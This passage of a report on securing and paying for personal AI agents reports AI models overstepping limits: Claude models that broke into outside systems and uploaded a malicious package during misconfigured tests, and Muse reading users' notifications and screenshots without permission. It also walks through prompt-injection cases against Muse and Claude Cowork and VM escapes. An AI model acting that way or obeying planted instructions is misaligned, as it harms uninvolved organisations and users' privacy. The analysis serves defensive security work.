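If one company's agent passes malicious text to another company's agent, the first company may never learn what happened next. The second company or its agent may notice, and Chan and colleagues would let the agent file an incident report itself. These reports matter most for agents that people run on their own computers, since no provider monitors them. The recipients would need a way to filter out false reports, because an attacker could send thousands to distract investigators from a real one.

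Companies also have a reason not to report incidents, since a report may link their name to an unsafe product. Aviation deals with this through confidential reporting, which Chan and colleagues suggest copying. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build shared tools that bring in revenue, such as ways for agents to communicate, but to underinvest in monitoring and incident reporting. They think this may justify government support. A legal duty to report incidents to a regulator does not by itself ensure that other companies are warned.

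Using a variety of models is meant to stop one flaw from affecting everyone. Hammond and colleagues recommend this, along with releasing updates gradually, because a few similar models are likely to run most agents. A provider could run its agents on two models, or at least use a different model for the monitor than for the agent.

Splitting agents between two models increases routine losses if the second model is less secure. Suppose an attack takes over 0.1% of agents on a provider's best model and 1% of those on its second-best. If all ten million agents run on the best model, the attack takes over 10,000. If half run on each, it takes over 55,000. In return, an attack that worked on every copy of the best model but failed on the other would reach five million agents instead of ten million. Splitting the population therefore makes sense mainly when the two models are almost equally secure,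 or when the operator fears a rare disaster much more than routine losses. Overlapping training data may also give different companies' models the same weaknesses.

### What exists in 2026

Payment companies have working systems for identifying purchases made by agents. In January 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia for holders of Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can all tell when an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services in the same period. Card networks have an advantage here because they already have contracts with the banks on both sides of a payment and established ways to handle disputes.

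Elsewhere, tools for identifying agents exist, but few organisations can rely on them. Agents can identify themselves to websites through Web Bot Auth, a method for signing web requests, but most sites cannot make them do so. A site that spots an unlabelled agent can turn it away, as Amazon says it did with Muse. A company can issue identities to its own agents, as Microsoft's customers can for agents with cloud PCs, but it has little reason to issue them to anyone else's. Reid and colleagues consider the technical standards for decentralised identity mature but find no widely trusted issuer. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled by giving websites free certificates for encrypted connections.

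Public registries of agents also exist, but a listing proves little. In AI Village, a long-running experiment by Sage, agents registered themselves on one called a2aregistry.org. Project NANDA at MIT is building a federated registry, run by many institutions, that would also give agents reputation scores. Those scores would come partly from other agents' reports, which one owner with many agents could fake. UK AI Security Institute research cited by Reid and colleagues found that, in directories of servers that offer tools to agents, the share of servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

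Demand from businesses may still be low. When the same researchers consulted Australian and other companies in mid-2026, they found that few deliberately connected agents to one another and none used formal protocols to link agents across several business functions. Personal agents have moved faster because their owners don't need approval from a risk department.

### Privacy, forgery and who would be in charge

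Identifiers could make surveillance easier. If an agent does someone's shopping, banking and correspondence, a record of the agent is close to a record of the person, and Chan and colleagues warn that governments or providers could abuse it. Loss of anonymity could also deter whistleblowers. Defenders reply that a website seldom needs a name. It often needs to know only that two requests came from the same person, so an operator could give each site a different pseudonym for each user. The operator would reveal the name only for a legal claim, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. This protects users from websites better than it protects them from the operator, or from anyone who steals or demands the operator's records.

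Forgery is a smaller problem than theft and careless certification. A signature stops strangers from inventing an identifier but not from stealing a key, and certifiers can fail to check anything. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checks, and one study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Chan and colleagues respond that certifiers need oversight of their own and should certify only what someone can verify, such as which tools an agent can use, and not a promise that it will never misbehave.

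Compulsory registration would be harder for a student with a home-made agent than for Meta. Issuing identifiers automatically and for free would remove most of the burden, and a rule could exempt agents that neither spend money nor contact strangers. But small developers could lose out even without a law if large shops and banks admitted only agents with identifiers from a few big companies, because other agents would be shut out of the most useful parts of the web. Hammond and colleagues want minimum standards for interoperability partly to prevent this kind of lock-in.

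The hardest objection to answer is that no single body sees the whole population. Gardhouse and colleagues find that even the EU's AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities and a central AI Office, which may delay intervention against agents. Reid and colleagues add that on the open web, no platform sits between all the participants and can monitor them. Supporters of population-level governance answer that partial views may be enough for many problems. A card network can spot a surge of payments, a marketplace can notice prices rising in step, and a cloud company can tell when one customer starts an unusual number of agents. Detecting a problem spread thinly across all three would still require someone to combine their information, and methods for doing that without pooling private data are at an early stage.

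## Does isolation hold, and what does it leave open?

Of the four views, confinement is the easiest to test. On this view, ordinary software will keep the damage within fixed limits, whatever goes wrong with an agent. During 2026, researchers found ways through several of those limits. In other cases the limits held, but the agent still caused harm through a route its operator had deliberately left open.

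### A sixteen-year-old flaw in KVM

Muse and the microVM software Firecracker both depend on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. A serious flaw in KVM, named Januscape, became public on 6 July 2026 (Arnold, 2026, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*). It lets code inside a VM corrupt the host kernel's memory, because KVM keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, which gives an attacker a chance to change the contents. Paganini (2026), in *Januscape*, reports that the flaw had been in Linux since August 2010, and that this was the first publicly documented attack from a KVM guest on its host to work on both Intel and AMD processors.

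The public demonstration only crashes the host, but that is serious for a service with one VM per user. Linux Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* points out that a crash could take down every customer's VM on the server. Stealing other customers' data would take a more elaborate attack. Hyunwoo Kim, who published the details, says Januscape was the basis of an attack in kvmCTF, Google's programme that pays people to break KVM in a test laboratory, so the flaw probably allows more than a crash. UW–Madison knew of no attacks on real systems when its *Cybersecurity Announcement* urged administrators to install the patch quickly.

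The flaw affects nested virtualization, which lets a VM run other VMs inside itself. Few personal agents need this, so a provider can probably reduce its exposure by switching it off. MicroVMs simulate fewer devices, but that doesn't protect them from a flaw in KVM itself.

An escape from one VM doesn't necessarily expose every user. Suppose a provider runs ten million VMs on 100,000 servers, with 100 on each (the 100 is a guess). An attacker who escapes one VM can reach the 99 others on that server. With 1,000 accounts, each on a different server, the attacker could reach about 99,000 people, or 1% of users. The damage would be much worse if the server had access to the provider's internal systems, because one escape might then lead to the databases behind the whole service.

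### Meta's repairs before the launch of Muse

Meta was close to that worse case in August. Koebler, who saw internal documents and spoke to an anonymous source at the company, reported that at least one of the flaws Meta was fixing could have given an ordinary Muse user access to sensitive Meta databases. Several of the flaws were in the Linux virtualization software, and at least one was related to the KVM flaw from July. The matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, and several security teams worked nights and weekends on it.

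The work began on 27 August, more than seven weeks after the Januscape disclosure and less than two weeks before Muse's launch on 8 September. Meta executives told staff that it had lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after the first customers arrived. It is unclear why a flaw known since early July still needed urgent work in late August, though Meta may have been dealing with a newer variant.

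The teams limited which parts of the system an agent could reach and which network addresses the agents' servers could contact. The address restriction does the most to protect users as a whole, because it limits what an attacker can reach after an escape.

Koebler's unnamed source said that the hurry had produced "half-baked protections" and that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. This is one person's account of what colleagues think, and Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch is not unusual. Meta also found these flaws before any customer could use them. Nothing public shows how well the repairs have held. Meta still pays its highest bounty, $300,000, for an escape from a Muse VM. The most serious category it lists is an escape that reaches Meta's production systems and users beyond Muse.

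### From one web page to a user's logins

In November the security firm NebuSec showed how much an attacker could take without leaving a single user's VM. Muse's agent runs in a container, and the Sentinel and the stored logins are outside it but share its VM and kernel. Sheasha had written at launch that all outside traffic went through a Sentinel "which the agent can't override".

NebuSec prepared a malicious web page and got Muse to export it as a document, which Muse does using the Chromium browser. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, this let the researchers run their own code inside the container. A known weakness in how the Sentinel handled outgoing requests then let them send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server. They could also alter what Muse remembered. The user never received an approval request. The Hacker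 News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) describes how they then used a Linux kernel flaw to take over the whole VM, including the saved files, the credential store and the Sentinel itself.

The outer boundary held, since NebuSec did not reach the underlying server or anyone else's VM, but the inner boundary failed completely. For the affected user, this may be nearly as bad as a full escape, because their VM holds the logins to their other accounts. TechRadar reports that NebuSec developed its kernel attacks with an automated tool. As such tools improve, a container that shares a kernel with the software guarding it may become a weaker barrier.

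Confining each break-in to one VM also doesn't limit how many occur, because a page on the open web can attack every agent that processes it. If one in a thousand of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users had run into such a page, 2,500 people could have lost their data even though every VM was properly isolated.

NebuSec says Muse's team fixed every flaw before the research came out. Meta has not publicly confirmed this. There are no reports of real attacks, but NebuSec doesn't say in its write-up whether anyone took users' data before the fixes.

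An earlier flaw, which an outside researcher reported in September, could also have given an attacker access to one user's VM, including its emails and files, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. The attack worked only if the user asked Muse to process a link to a compromised page and then chose "allow" on a prompt that carried a security notice, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. Meta lowered its severity rating for the flaw and made the warning more prominent. A more prominent warning may not be enough, given that Anthropic's testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands they received.

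### Mistakes in the software around the boundary

The largest bounty Meta has paid for Muse was for a faulty login check. According to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, which covers Meta's disclosure of 2 November 2026, the check trusted any web request with a header (a label on the request) that a local proxy added. After a system migration put a second proxy in the path, requests from outside could carry the trusted header too. A researcher used this to read conversations and access tokens on the VMs where Meta's employees were testing Muse.

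Separate VMs did not prevent this, because the researcher came in through a service that had legitimate access to them. The discovery came about four months before launch, and Meta shut down the service and stopped trusting local requests by default. It hasn't disclosed how many test machines the flaw exposed, what the tokens allowed, or whether it revoked them. If Meta had done the same migration after launch, the exposed machines might have belonged to customers.

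By November the bounty programme had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings, out of more than 630 submissions. Two $90,000 awards went to attacks on the filters around the model. In one, a web page imitated the messages of Muse's browsing tool and got the agent to take actions its safeguards should have blocked. In the other, specially formatted text got past the filter that hides one-time passcodes in email. Anyone who can read those codes can often log in to the accounts that send them. Meta says its classifiers now detect the imitation attack and 100 variations of it, but it has not published an outside check or a false positive rate.

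Meta paid less for flaws in the apps. It paid $50,000 for one that let a malicious Android app open its own page in a privileged part of Muse, and $1,000 for a Mac flaw that required access to the computer. The totals include only flaws that outsiders looked for and found, so they are a poor guide to how many remain.

Claude Code had a similar problem. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code running before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a stranger's project could run its own commands before the user answered. The fault was in the order of these two steps and did not involve the sandbox. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads those settings.

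### Data that leaves by permitted routes

Anthropic writes of the leak from Claude Cowork: "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." A planted file contained a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account and hidden instructions that made Claude upload a user's files. Anthropic later added a proxy that checks each request's token and blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

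The new proxy runs inside the VM, so an attacker who took over the whole VM might bypass it, as NebuSec did with the Sentinel. Anthropic has partly allowed for this by enforcing two of the six main isolation mechanisms it counts around Cowork's VM from outside the VM's kernel, where they would survive a complete takeover of the VM.

The phishing test, in which Claude sent off an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs, required no technical flaw. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. Someone later shared the working prompt on the company's Slack for staff to discuss, and a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a canary to the thread to detect any agent that picked up the text. Agents in separate sandboxes can still read the same messages, so an attack can spread through those messages without crossing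 any technical boundary.

Muse's largest confirmed exposure of customers' data also involved no break-in. When a user created a link to share a conversation, Muse put the conversation's title in the web address. Those titles then appeared in public records of internet addresses, which anyone could search. Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* reports that the security firm Claroc found 6,800 shared conversations this way, including a small-business loan application and a bank fraud alert with partial account details. The users presumably meant to share these conversations only with people they sent the link to. Meta paused the feature.

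An agent can also collect data from outside its VM in ways its owner doesn't expect. *Not a-Muse-d!*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she had never connected Signal to Muse. Reuters reproduced this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute. On Android, Muse read the phone's notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

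Meta replied that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant, but the people who wrote the messages had not given Muse any permission. A VM in the cloud could not have helped, because the messages came from the user's own devices. Apple has since restricted the use of its accessibility tools on Macs and introduced separate permissions for agents.

### Closed tests with an open connection

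Companies normally use environments with no outside connection to test how well their models can attack computer systems. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a mistake by the testing company Irregular let Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 get into an outside company's systems and make changes.

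The boundary was missing in these cases, so nobody had to defeat it. The victims were organisations that had no part in the tests. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they did, but it judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Telling a model that nothing around it is real removes much of its reason for restraint, leaving the network settings as almost the only safeguard.

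Personal agents receive no such instruction and have fewer reasons to attack anyone. The configuration problem still applies to them, because a provider creates millions of VMs from the same settings, so one wrong rule could be in every copy. An inexpensive precaution is to have each new environment try to contact a forbidden address before the agent starts, and cancel the start if the attempt succeeds.

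### Leaks through shared model servers

Agents send their text to shared model servers, however well the provider separates their VMs. Reuters reviewed internal posts by Meta employees who suspected that Muse was mixing up accounts. One had received two bank balances, $2,722.58 and $5,899.57, although he had never discussed banking with Muse. Others got answers to questions they had never asked. Meta said that many of these messages were hallucinations and that it had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the figures were real.

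Both explanations are plausible. Language models easily invent exact amounts, and a real mix-up could happen without a broken VM if the software that carries text between the VMs and the model servers delivered a reply to the wrong person. Meta could search other users' data for those two balances, but that might mean looking inside private VMs, which its policy forbids.

Prompt caching can cause a subtler leak. Model servers often keep the results of processing the beginning of a text and reuse them when another request begins the same way, which saves work and makes the reply start sooner. If all customers share one cache, someone can send a guess, measure the delay and learn whether another customer recently sent a text with the same opening.

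This reveals only whether a guess was right, and the guess must match from the first word. The attack therefore works better on short, predictable texts than on the long personal notes an agent loads. A provider can close the leak by keeping a separate cache for each account's private text and sharing only what is the same for everyone, such as the harness's instructions. Stronger VMs would not help, because the delay arises on the model servers.

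### What security staff can no longer see

The VM that confines Claude in Cowork also prevents companies' intrusion-detection software from monitoring activity inside it, so the whole VM appears as one opaque process. Corporate security teams asked Anthropic about this when evaluating Cowork, and Anthropic advises other developers to prepare early for the same questions. An organisation that must show regulators what runs on its computers may have to choose between a well-confined agent and one that its security team can inspect.

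A provider that hosts millions of VMs also has trouble investigating break-ins. Muse keeps safety classifiers and the user's data on the same VM as the agent. After a takeover as complete as NebuSec's, an attacker might be able to alter any evidence stored there, so investigators would need records from outside the VM, such as network logs. Meta's planned Confidential VM would make investigation harder still, because if only the user held the key, Meta's staff could not examine a hijacked machine without the user's help.

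### Standard parts and custom parts

Anthropic has concluded from its products that the weakest layer tends to be the one a company builds itself. Hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp (the Linux filter for system calls) have been dependable, while Anthropic's own allowlist proxy failed. Anthropic says this is because well-resourced attackers have tested the standard parts for far longer than AI agents have existed. A new proxy has had no such testing, so Anthropic concentrated its reviews on the newer parts.

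The cases at the two companies fit this lesson only in part:

| Failure | Where the fault was | Known reach | Possible reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Januscape | KVM, a standard part | Test systems | Every VM on the same server |
| Escapes fixed before Muse's launch | Mostly standard Linux software | No known victims | Sensitive Meta databases |
| Muse login check | Meta's own software | Test VMs of Meta staff | Not disclosed |
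| NebuSec's attack | Muse's browser, the Sentinel and the Linux kernel | A demonstration in one VM | Each user whose agent processed a malicious page |
| Cowork upload | Anthropic's own proxy | A researcher's demonstration | Each user with a planted file in a shared folder |
| Shared Muse chats | Meta's scheme for naming links | 6,800 conversations | Anyone who had shared a chat by link |

Mistakes in custom software led to the access to Meta employees' test data and the exposure of shared chats, but the flaws with the widest possible reach were mostly in Linux, which is very standard software. Anthropic's good experience with standard parts also comes partly from an easier setting. Cowork's VMs run on customers' own computers under Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor, so someone who escaped from one would reach that customer's computer, not a server running other customers' agents. Claude.ai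 is more comparable to Muse because it runs on shared servers, but its containers last for one session and hold much less.

The Januscape flaw went sixteen years without a public report, so a clean record proves little. Standard parts are still usually the better choice, because a company that wrote its own hypervisor would almost certainly make more mistakes than the developers of KVM. But a flaw in a standard part affects every operator that uses it, and everyone learns of it on the same day. Operators then have to update their servers before attackers can turn a published demonstration into a working escape. They also have to restrict what each server can reach, in case the update comes too late.

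## What an agent for every user costs

An operator running an agent pays for inference, which is the computing a model does to read text and write a reply, and for the VM or container in which the agent's tools run. It also pays to store the agent's state, even while the agent is idle, and for logging and monitoring, in which software records and checks what the agent does. The large operators have not published a breakdown of these costs, but price lists for rented models and machines show what a small company would pay to offer a similar agent in late 2026. Meta and OpenAI probably pay less, since they run their own models.

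### A light user and a heavy user

Model companies charge by the token, at different rates for new input, cached input and output. Cached input is text the server has processed recently, and it costs far less than new input. Agents use a lot of it because most of their input stays the same from one turn to the next.

Suppose a light user's agent runs five times a day, for a morning briefing, three inbox checks and one small request. Each run makes ten model calls. A call averages 20,000 input tokens, nine tenths of them cached, and 300 output tokens. A run therefore uses 20,000 new input tokens, 180,000 cached tokens and 3,000 output tokens. For GPT-6.1 Terra, one of its smaller models, OpenAI charges large business customers $1 per million new input tokens, 5 cents per million cached tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The run costs 2 + 0.9 + 1.5 = 4.4 cents, and 150 runs a month cost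 $6.60.

*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*, a price list from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, includes an example of about the right size, a ten-minute session with ten model calls. The processor works for only one of those minutes because the agent spends the rest waiting for the model, a website or a person, and AWS does not charge for an idle processor. Memory use varies between 1 and 2.5 GB. The computing environment for the session costs 0.67 cents, so 150 sessions cost about $1.

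The agent's state might be 10 GB of files and saved memory, plus 500 short notes that it can search. At AWS's prices, this would cost about 70 cents a month, more than half of it for the notes.

Logging costs little. A token is about four characters of English, so a copy of everything the model received in one run takes up about 0.8 MB, and recording a month of these copies costs 6 cents. Having a model read the logs costs much more. AWS charges about 4 cents for its own evaluators to grade a 15,000-token conversation on one measure. AWS's example company grades only 2% of its live conversations. At that rate, the light user would have three runs graded a month, for 12 cents.

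Each day, a heavy user's agent does 20 of these short runs and two long jobs, such as planning a trip or building a spreadsheet. Each long job takes an hour and 100 model calls, with 60,000 tokens of input and 500 of output per call. It runs on a machine with 4 GB of memory and two processors that are busy a fifth of the time. The agent keeps 50 GB of files and 5,000 notes.

| Monthly cost at list prices | Light user | Heavy user |
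|---|---|---|
| Inference on GPT-6.1 Terra | $6.60 | $94 |
| Computing environment | $1.00 | $11 |
| Stored state | $0.70 | $5 |
| Full logs, with a model grading 2% of runs | $0.20 | $2 |
| Total with GPT-6.1 Terra | $8.50 | $112 |
| Total with GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model | $2.70 | $30 |
| Total with GPT-6.2 Astra, a large model | $55 | $767 |
| Total with GPT-6 Astra, which first powered Dots | $81 | $1,170 |

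Inference makes up about four fifths of both bills on Terra, so the choice of model matters far more than the choice between a container and a VM. But when the light user runs on Luna, the smallest model, the machine, storage and logs cost more than twice as much as the inference.

The totals depend heavily on the assumptions. Without caching, the light user's inference would cost about $32 instead of $6.60. OpenAI's developer price list, *Flagship models*, also includes a charge for storing text in the cache, which would add at most 75 cents, and a fee of one cent per web search, which would add $1.50 if every run made one. The cost of the environment also varies. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists a fee of 8 cents an hour for hosting an agent, or $2 for the light user's 25 hours a month. OpenAI's containers would cost $2.25 for those hours with 1 GB of memory and $9 with 4 GB.

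### Sleep, snapshots and waking

Those 25 hours are about 3.5% of a month. If the operator left the machine running the rest of the time, 2 GB of memory alone would cost about $24 at AWS's rate, nearly three times the light user's total bill on Terra. With Muse's reported 8 GB per user, the memory would cost $97.

Saving idle agents to disk greatly reduces the memory a large service needs. Ten million agents that each hold 2 GB need 20 petabytes of memory, or 20,000 servers with a terabyte each. If only 5% are active and the operator saves the rest to disk, they need 1 petabyte, or 1,000 servers. At AWS's prices, this cuts the memory bill from about $243 million a month to $12 million, and storing the idle agents on disk adds less than half a million.

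To put a VM to sleep, the hypervisor pauses it and writes the contents of its memory and the state of its processor and devices to a file, called a snapshot. The server can then give that memory to another agent. A small service outside the VM keeps the agent's timers and listens for messages. When the briefing is due or the user writes, this service picks a server with room, loads the snapshot and lets the VM continue from where it stopped. A browser page that was open is still open, although the website may have logged the user out.

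A simpler method is to save only the agent's files and notes, then start a fresh machine next time. This takes less storage and gives an intruder less chance to stay hidden in a running program, but any unfinished program has to start again. Snapshots need care because they can contain passwords that were in memory, and because a VM resumed after six weeks still runs the kernel it had when it was suspended. An operator that patched its running VMs against a flaw would still have to patch the suspended ones as they resumed.

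Several commercial services reclaim memory from idle agents or suspend them. AWS takes back memory that a session has not used for 120 seconds, even if the session is still open. *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* (Tarre, 2026) describes another service that keeps a session for up to 14 days and lets teams suspend it during quiet periods. Cloudflare's isolates hibernate when an agent is idle and store its state, according to Carey and Carroll in *Your agent needs a computer, not a container*.

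The 5% is an average, but operators have to buy enough memory for the peak, and many people want a briefing at about the same time. If all ten million users wanted ten minutes of work done between seven and eight in the morning, a sixth of the agents would be awake at once even if the operator spread the work evenly over the hour, and they would need 3.3 petabytes of memory. Time zones spread out demand more for a worldwide service than for one that operates in a single country. An operator can also prepare some briefings at five and hold them until they are needed.

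### How many processors?

With the slip in Cloudflare's estimate for America's knowledge workers corrected, 15 million agents would be awake at once, on 300,000 to 600,000 server processors. The estimate assumes 25 to 50 users per processor, which gives each awake agent two to four cores on a 100-core server chip. The reported Muse VM has two cores, so this density is about right if each agent keeps a full machine to itself. But AWS says agents typically spend 30–70% of their time waiting, and other agents could use the cores during those waits, so even the corrected processor count may be too high. Memory is harder to share because a waiting agent usually keeps what it has loaded. At 2 GB each, 15 million agents would need 30 petabytes.

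Carey and Carroll, whose employer Cloudflare sells isolates, argue that the world has nowhere near enough computing power for every company to give each user's agent a container. At Cloudflare's own density of 25 to 50 agents per processor, a billion agents running at once would need 20 to 40 million processors, which supports their point. But if the billion users were light users whose agents slept 96.5% of the time, only 35 million agents would be awake on average, and they would need 0.7 to 1.4 million processors. Those processors would be expensive, but a few very large companies could plausibly buy them over several years.

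Cloudflare's engineering advice is still sensible. Its design runs the harness in an isolate and starts a container only when a task needs one. An isolate is enough to edit files, process data or manage a code repository, but ordinary Linux programs and packages with compiled code need a container. Carey and Carroll report that the strongest models choose well between the two, and they aim for agents to need a container for less than 10% of their work. If an agent used a 2 GB container for a tenth of its active time and a few megabytes otherwise, its average memory use over that time would fall to about 0.2 GB.

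Some agents need a full VM, either to run old Windows programs or to keep several desktop programs open between runs, and a provider may want one for each customer just to isolate customers from one another. Muse and Dots would therefore save less by using isolates than a customer-service agent that looks up orders and writes replies. They could still suspend their VMs more often. A VM is idle while the model generates a response, and a harness that runs outside the VM can suspend it during a long wait.

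### What the companies charge and what they say it costs

Meta offers Muse free, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month for people who use it heavily. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users and that the subscriptions help cover the computing costs. Asianet Newsable reported that Zuckerberg said in October that paying customers would also get the most advanced models.

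Muse is expensive by Meta's standards. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Meta will start making money from it "somewhat sooner" than it usually does with new products. Meta does not charge everyone now because it first wants a large network of people and businesses using Muse. It plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse arranges. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* puts the average purchase at $200, though Asianet Newsable reports that just over a quarter of users average more than that. If the fee were 2%, which is a guess, a $200 purchase would bring in $4. A light user would then cover their estimated $8.50 monthly cost with a little over two such purchases, while a heavy user would need 28.

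Grok Bot, the agent Elon Musk's SpaceX launched in August, has no free version. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Grok Bot Costs Are Unsustainably High* lists plans at $30, $100 and $200. At the start of November, subscribers complained that they were reaching their weekly limits days early, and one estimated that the limits had roughly halved. Musk replied, without giving figures, that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". Grok's official account said the company had adjusted allocations because of the cost, and that a separate fault had also temporarily made the usage display read too high.

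Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, twice as many as in September, according to UA.News' *Musk says Grok Bot costs are too high*. If each paid at least $30 a month, revenue was at least $24 million a month. SpaceX also rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and its AI division took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter. Musk wants to split the capacity evenly between SpaceX's own AI products and outside customers. A processor that serves Grok Bot therefore costs SpaceX both its electricity and the rent another company would have paid for it.

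OpenAI's experience is the easiest to compare with the estimate, because its prices are public. Its agents, called Dots, launched in September on GPT-6 Astra, and subscribers needed a plan costing at least $100 a month. In early November Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, called Dots "on the compute-heavy side" (Nusca, 2026, *Will compute curtail the personal AI agent push?*). The next day OpenAI introduced a router that sends some tasks to GPT-6.1 Terra. It began testing Dots with a few $20 subscribers on 19 November, about two weeks before the general release to that plan.

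That order fits the estimated costs. At list prices, a light user costs $81 a month on GPT-6 Astra, about four times the price of the $20 plan, and $8.50 on Terra, less than half the plan's price. OpenAI also limits what heavy users can cost it. Bonifacic reported that jobs a dot starts in ChatGPT Work or Codex count toward the subscriber's usual limits. In the estimate, such jobs account for $67 of the heavy user's $94 inference bill. Dots also have daily caps that differ between the two plans, but OpenAI has not said what they are. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026) reports that OpenAI has temporarily raised the limits and that Enterprise customers can try Dots at no extra charge until 13 January 2027.

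### Do falling prices outrun growing use?

Prices for a fixed piece of work are falling quickly. Before 30 July 2026, the light user's run would have cost 14 cents on GPT-5.6 Terra, at the old prices listed in *Sol now costs over 20% less*. A price cut lowered this to 11 cents, and GPT-6.1 Terra, released in late October, lowered it to 4.4 cents, a fall of more than two thirds in three months. Prices for small models have fallen even faster. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at a tenth of the price of Haiku 4.5, but at half the price for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, which a long-running agent can easily reach.

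The best models have become cheaper more slowly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% below the previous version's price. Agents save a little more than that because they use so much cached text. OpenAI cut the cached rate of its largest model by 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which reduced the light user's bill on Astra by a third.

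Use is growing too. Musk told analysts that people use Grok more often as it becomes more capable. OpenAI doubled the Work and Codex allowance on its $100 and $500 plans in October, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The company is now preparing to give each dot an email address and is exploring letting dots attend meetings. A dot that takes notes through three hours of meetings a day would process far more text than one that writes a morning briefing.

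Zuckerberg aims to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and expects this to make the agent profitable. A billion light users at $8.50 a month would cost $102 billion a year, not far below the $135–145 billion that Meta expects to invest in total this year. A tenfold improvement would reduce that to about $10 billion. But the heavy user in the estimate costs 13 times as much as the light one, so if every light user became a heavy one, the whole gain would disappear.

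That much growth is unlikely to happen by itself, because operators decide how much their agents may do. The morning briefing will probably soon be too cheap to need rationing. For larger jobs, people will keep asking for more, and companies will limit use to what the subscription covers. As prices fall, agents will do more, and the operator's cost per user may hardly change. The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* reports that computing capacity is already the biggest constraint on offering Muse in more countries.

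### Where savings affect safety

Moving work to a smaller model is the largest saving available. OpenAI estimates that a $20 plan covers 5–45 messages on GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or 350–3,000 on the smaller Luna. But smaller models are often easier to fool, and a router that chooses models by task difficulty could add to the risk. Summarising an email from a stranger is easy, so the router would tend to give it to the smallest model, even though an attacker could hide instructions in the email. A safer router would also consider where the text came from. It could send anything written by outsiders to the model that resists attacks best, even if the task is simple, and use smaller models for work with the user's own files.

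Monitoring is the next obvious place to cut. Srikumar and Nguyen say that engineering budgets, not risk, currently decide what companies monitor. In the estimate, the expensive part is having a model read the logs. Grading every run on one measure would cost the light user's operator about $5.90 a month, nearly as much as the agent's own inference. Other checks are much cheaper. A classifier like Anthropic's, which adds about 1% to inference costs, would cost 7 cents a month, and OpenAI's wider monitoring, which it expects to add 20%, would cost $1.32. AWS charges 0.0025 cents to test one tool call against fixed rules, or less than 4 cents for the light user's 1,500 calls a month. An operator short of money therefore has little excuse for dropping the fixed rules or the logs, though it could reasonably run the other checks on only a sample of the agent's activity.

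OpenAI does not count automatic safety reviews toward the usage limits of people who sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account, so these users have no reason to turn the reviews off to save their allowance.

Operators can also save by putting several agents on one machine. For workloads that last for days, AWS rents out machines on which a customer can run many agents. Its example has eight processors and 16 GB of memory and costs about 32 cents an hour, including AWS's fee. The same capacity in separate microVMs costs $1.29 an hour, four times as much, if the processors are always busy. If they are busy only a tenth of the time, as in AWS's customer-support example, the microVMs cost about 37 cents an hour. Most personal agents spend much of their time waiting, so sharing a machine would save their operators little. It would save more for agents that compile software or process video for hours.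 Sharing is reasonable when the agents work for one customer on one project, as in AWS's example of a code writer, a reviewer and a tester, but the saving would not justify it if the agents belonged to unrelated customers.

Human approval costs the operator almost nothing, because the user supplies the time. Five requests a day at ten seconds each take 25 minutes a month. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $8.33, about as much as everything else the light user's agent costs. An operator that considers only its own costs will therefore tend to ask the user even when a monitor could have decided.

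Operators have a financial reason to cap how much an agent can do in a day, and the cap is also a useful safeguard because it stops an agent that is stuck in a loop or working for an attacker. The cap works less well if it stops an agent halfway through a job, such as after booking flights but before booking a hotel, so a harness should check that the remaining allowance covers a job before the agent starts spending the user's money.

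## Which failures are harder to find among millions of agents

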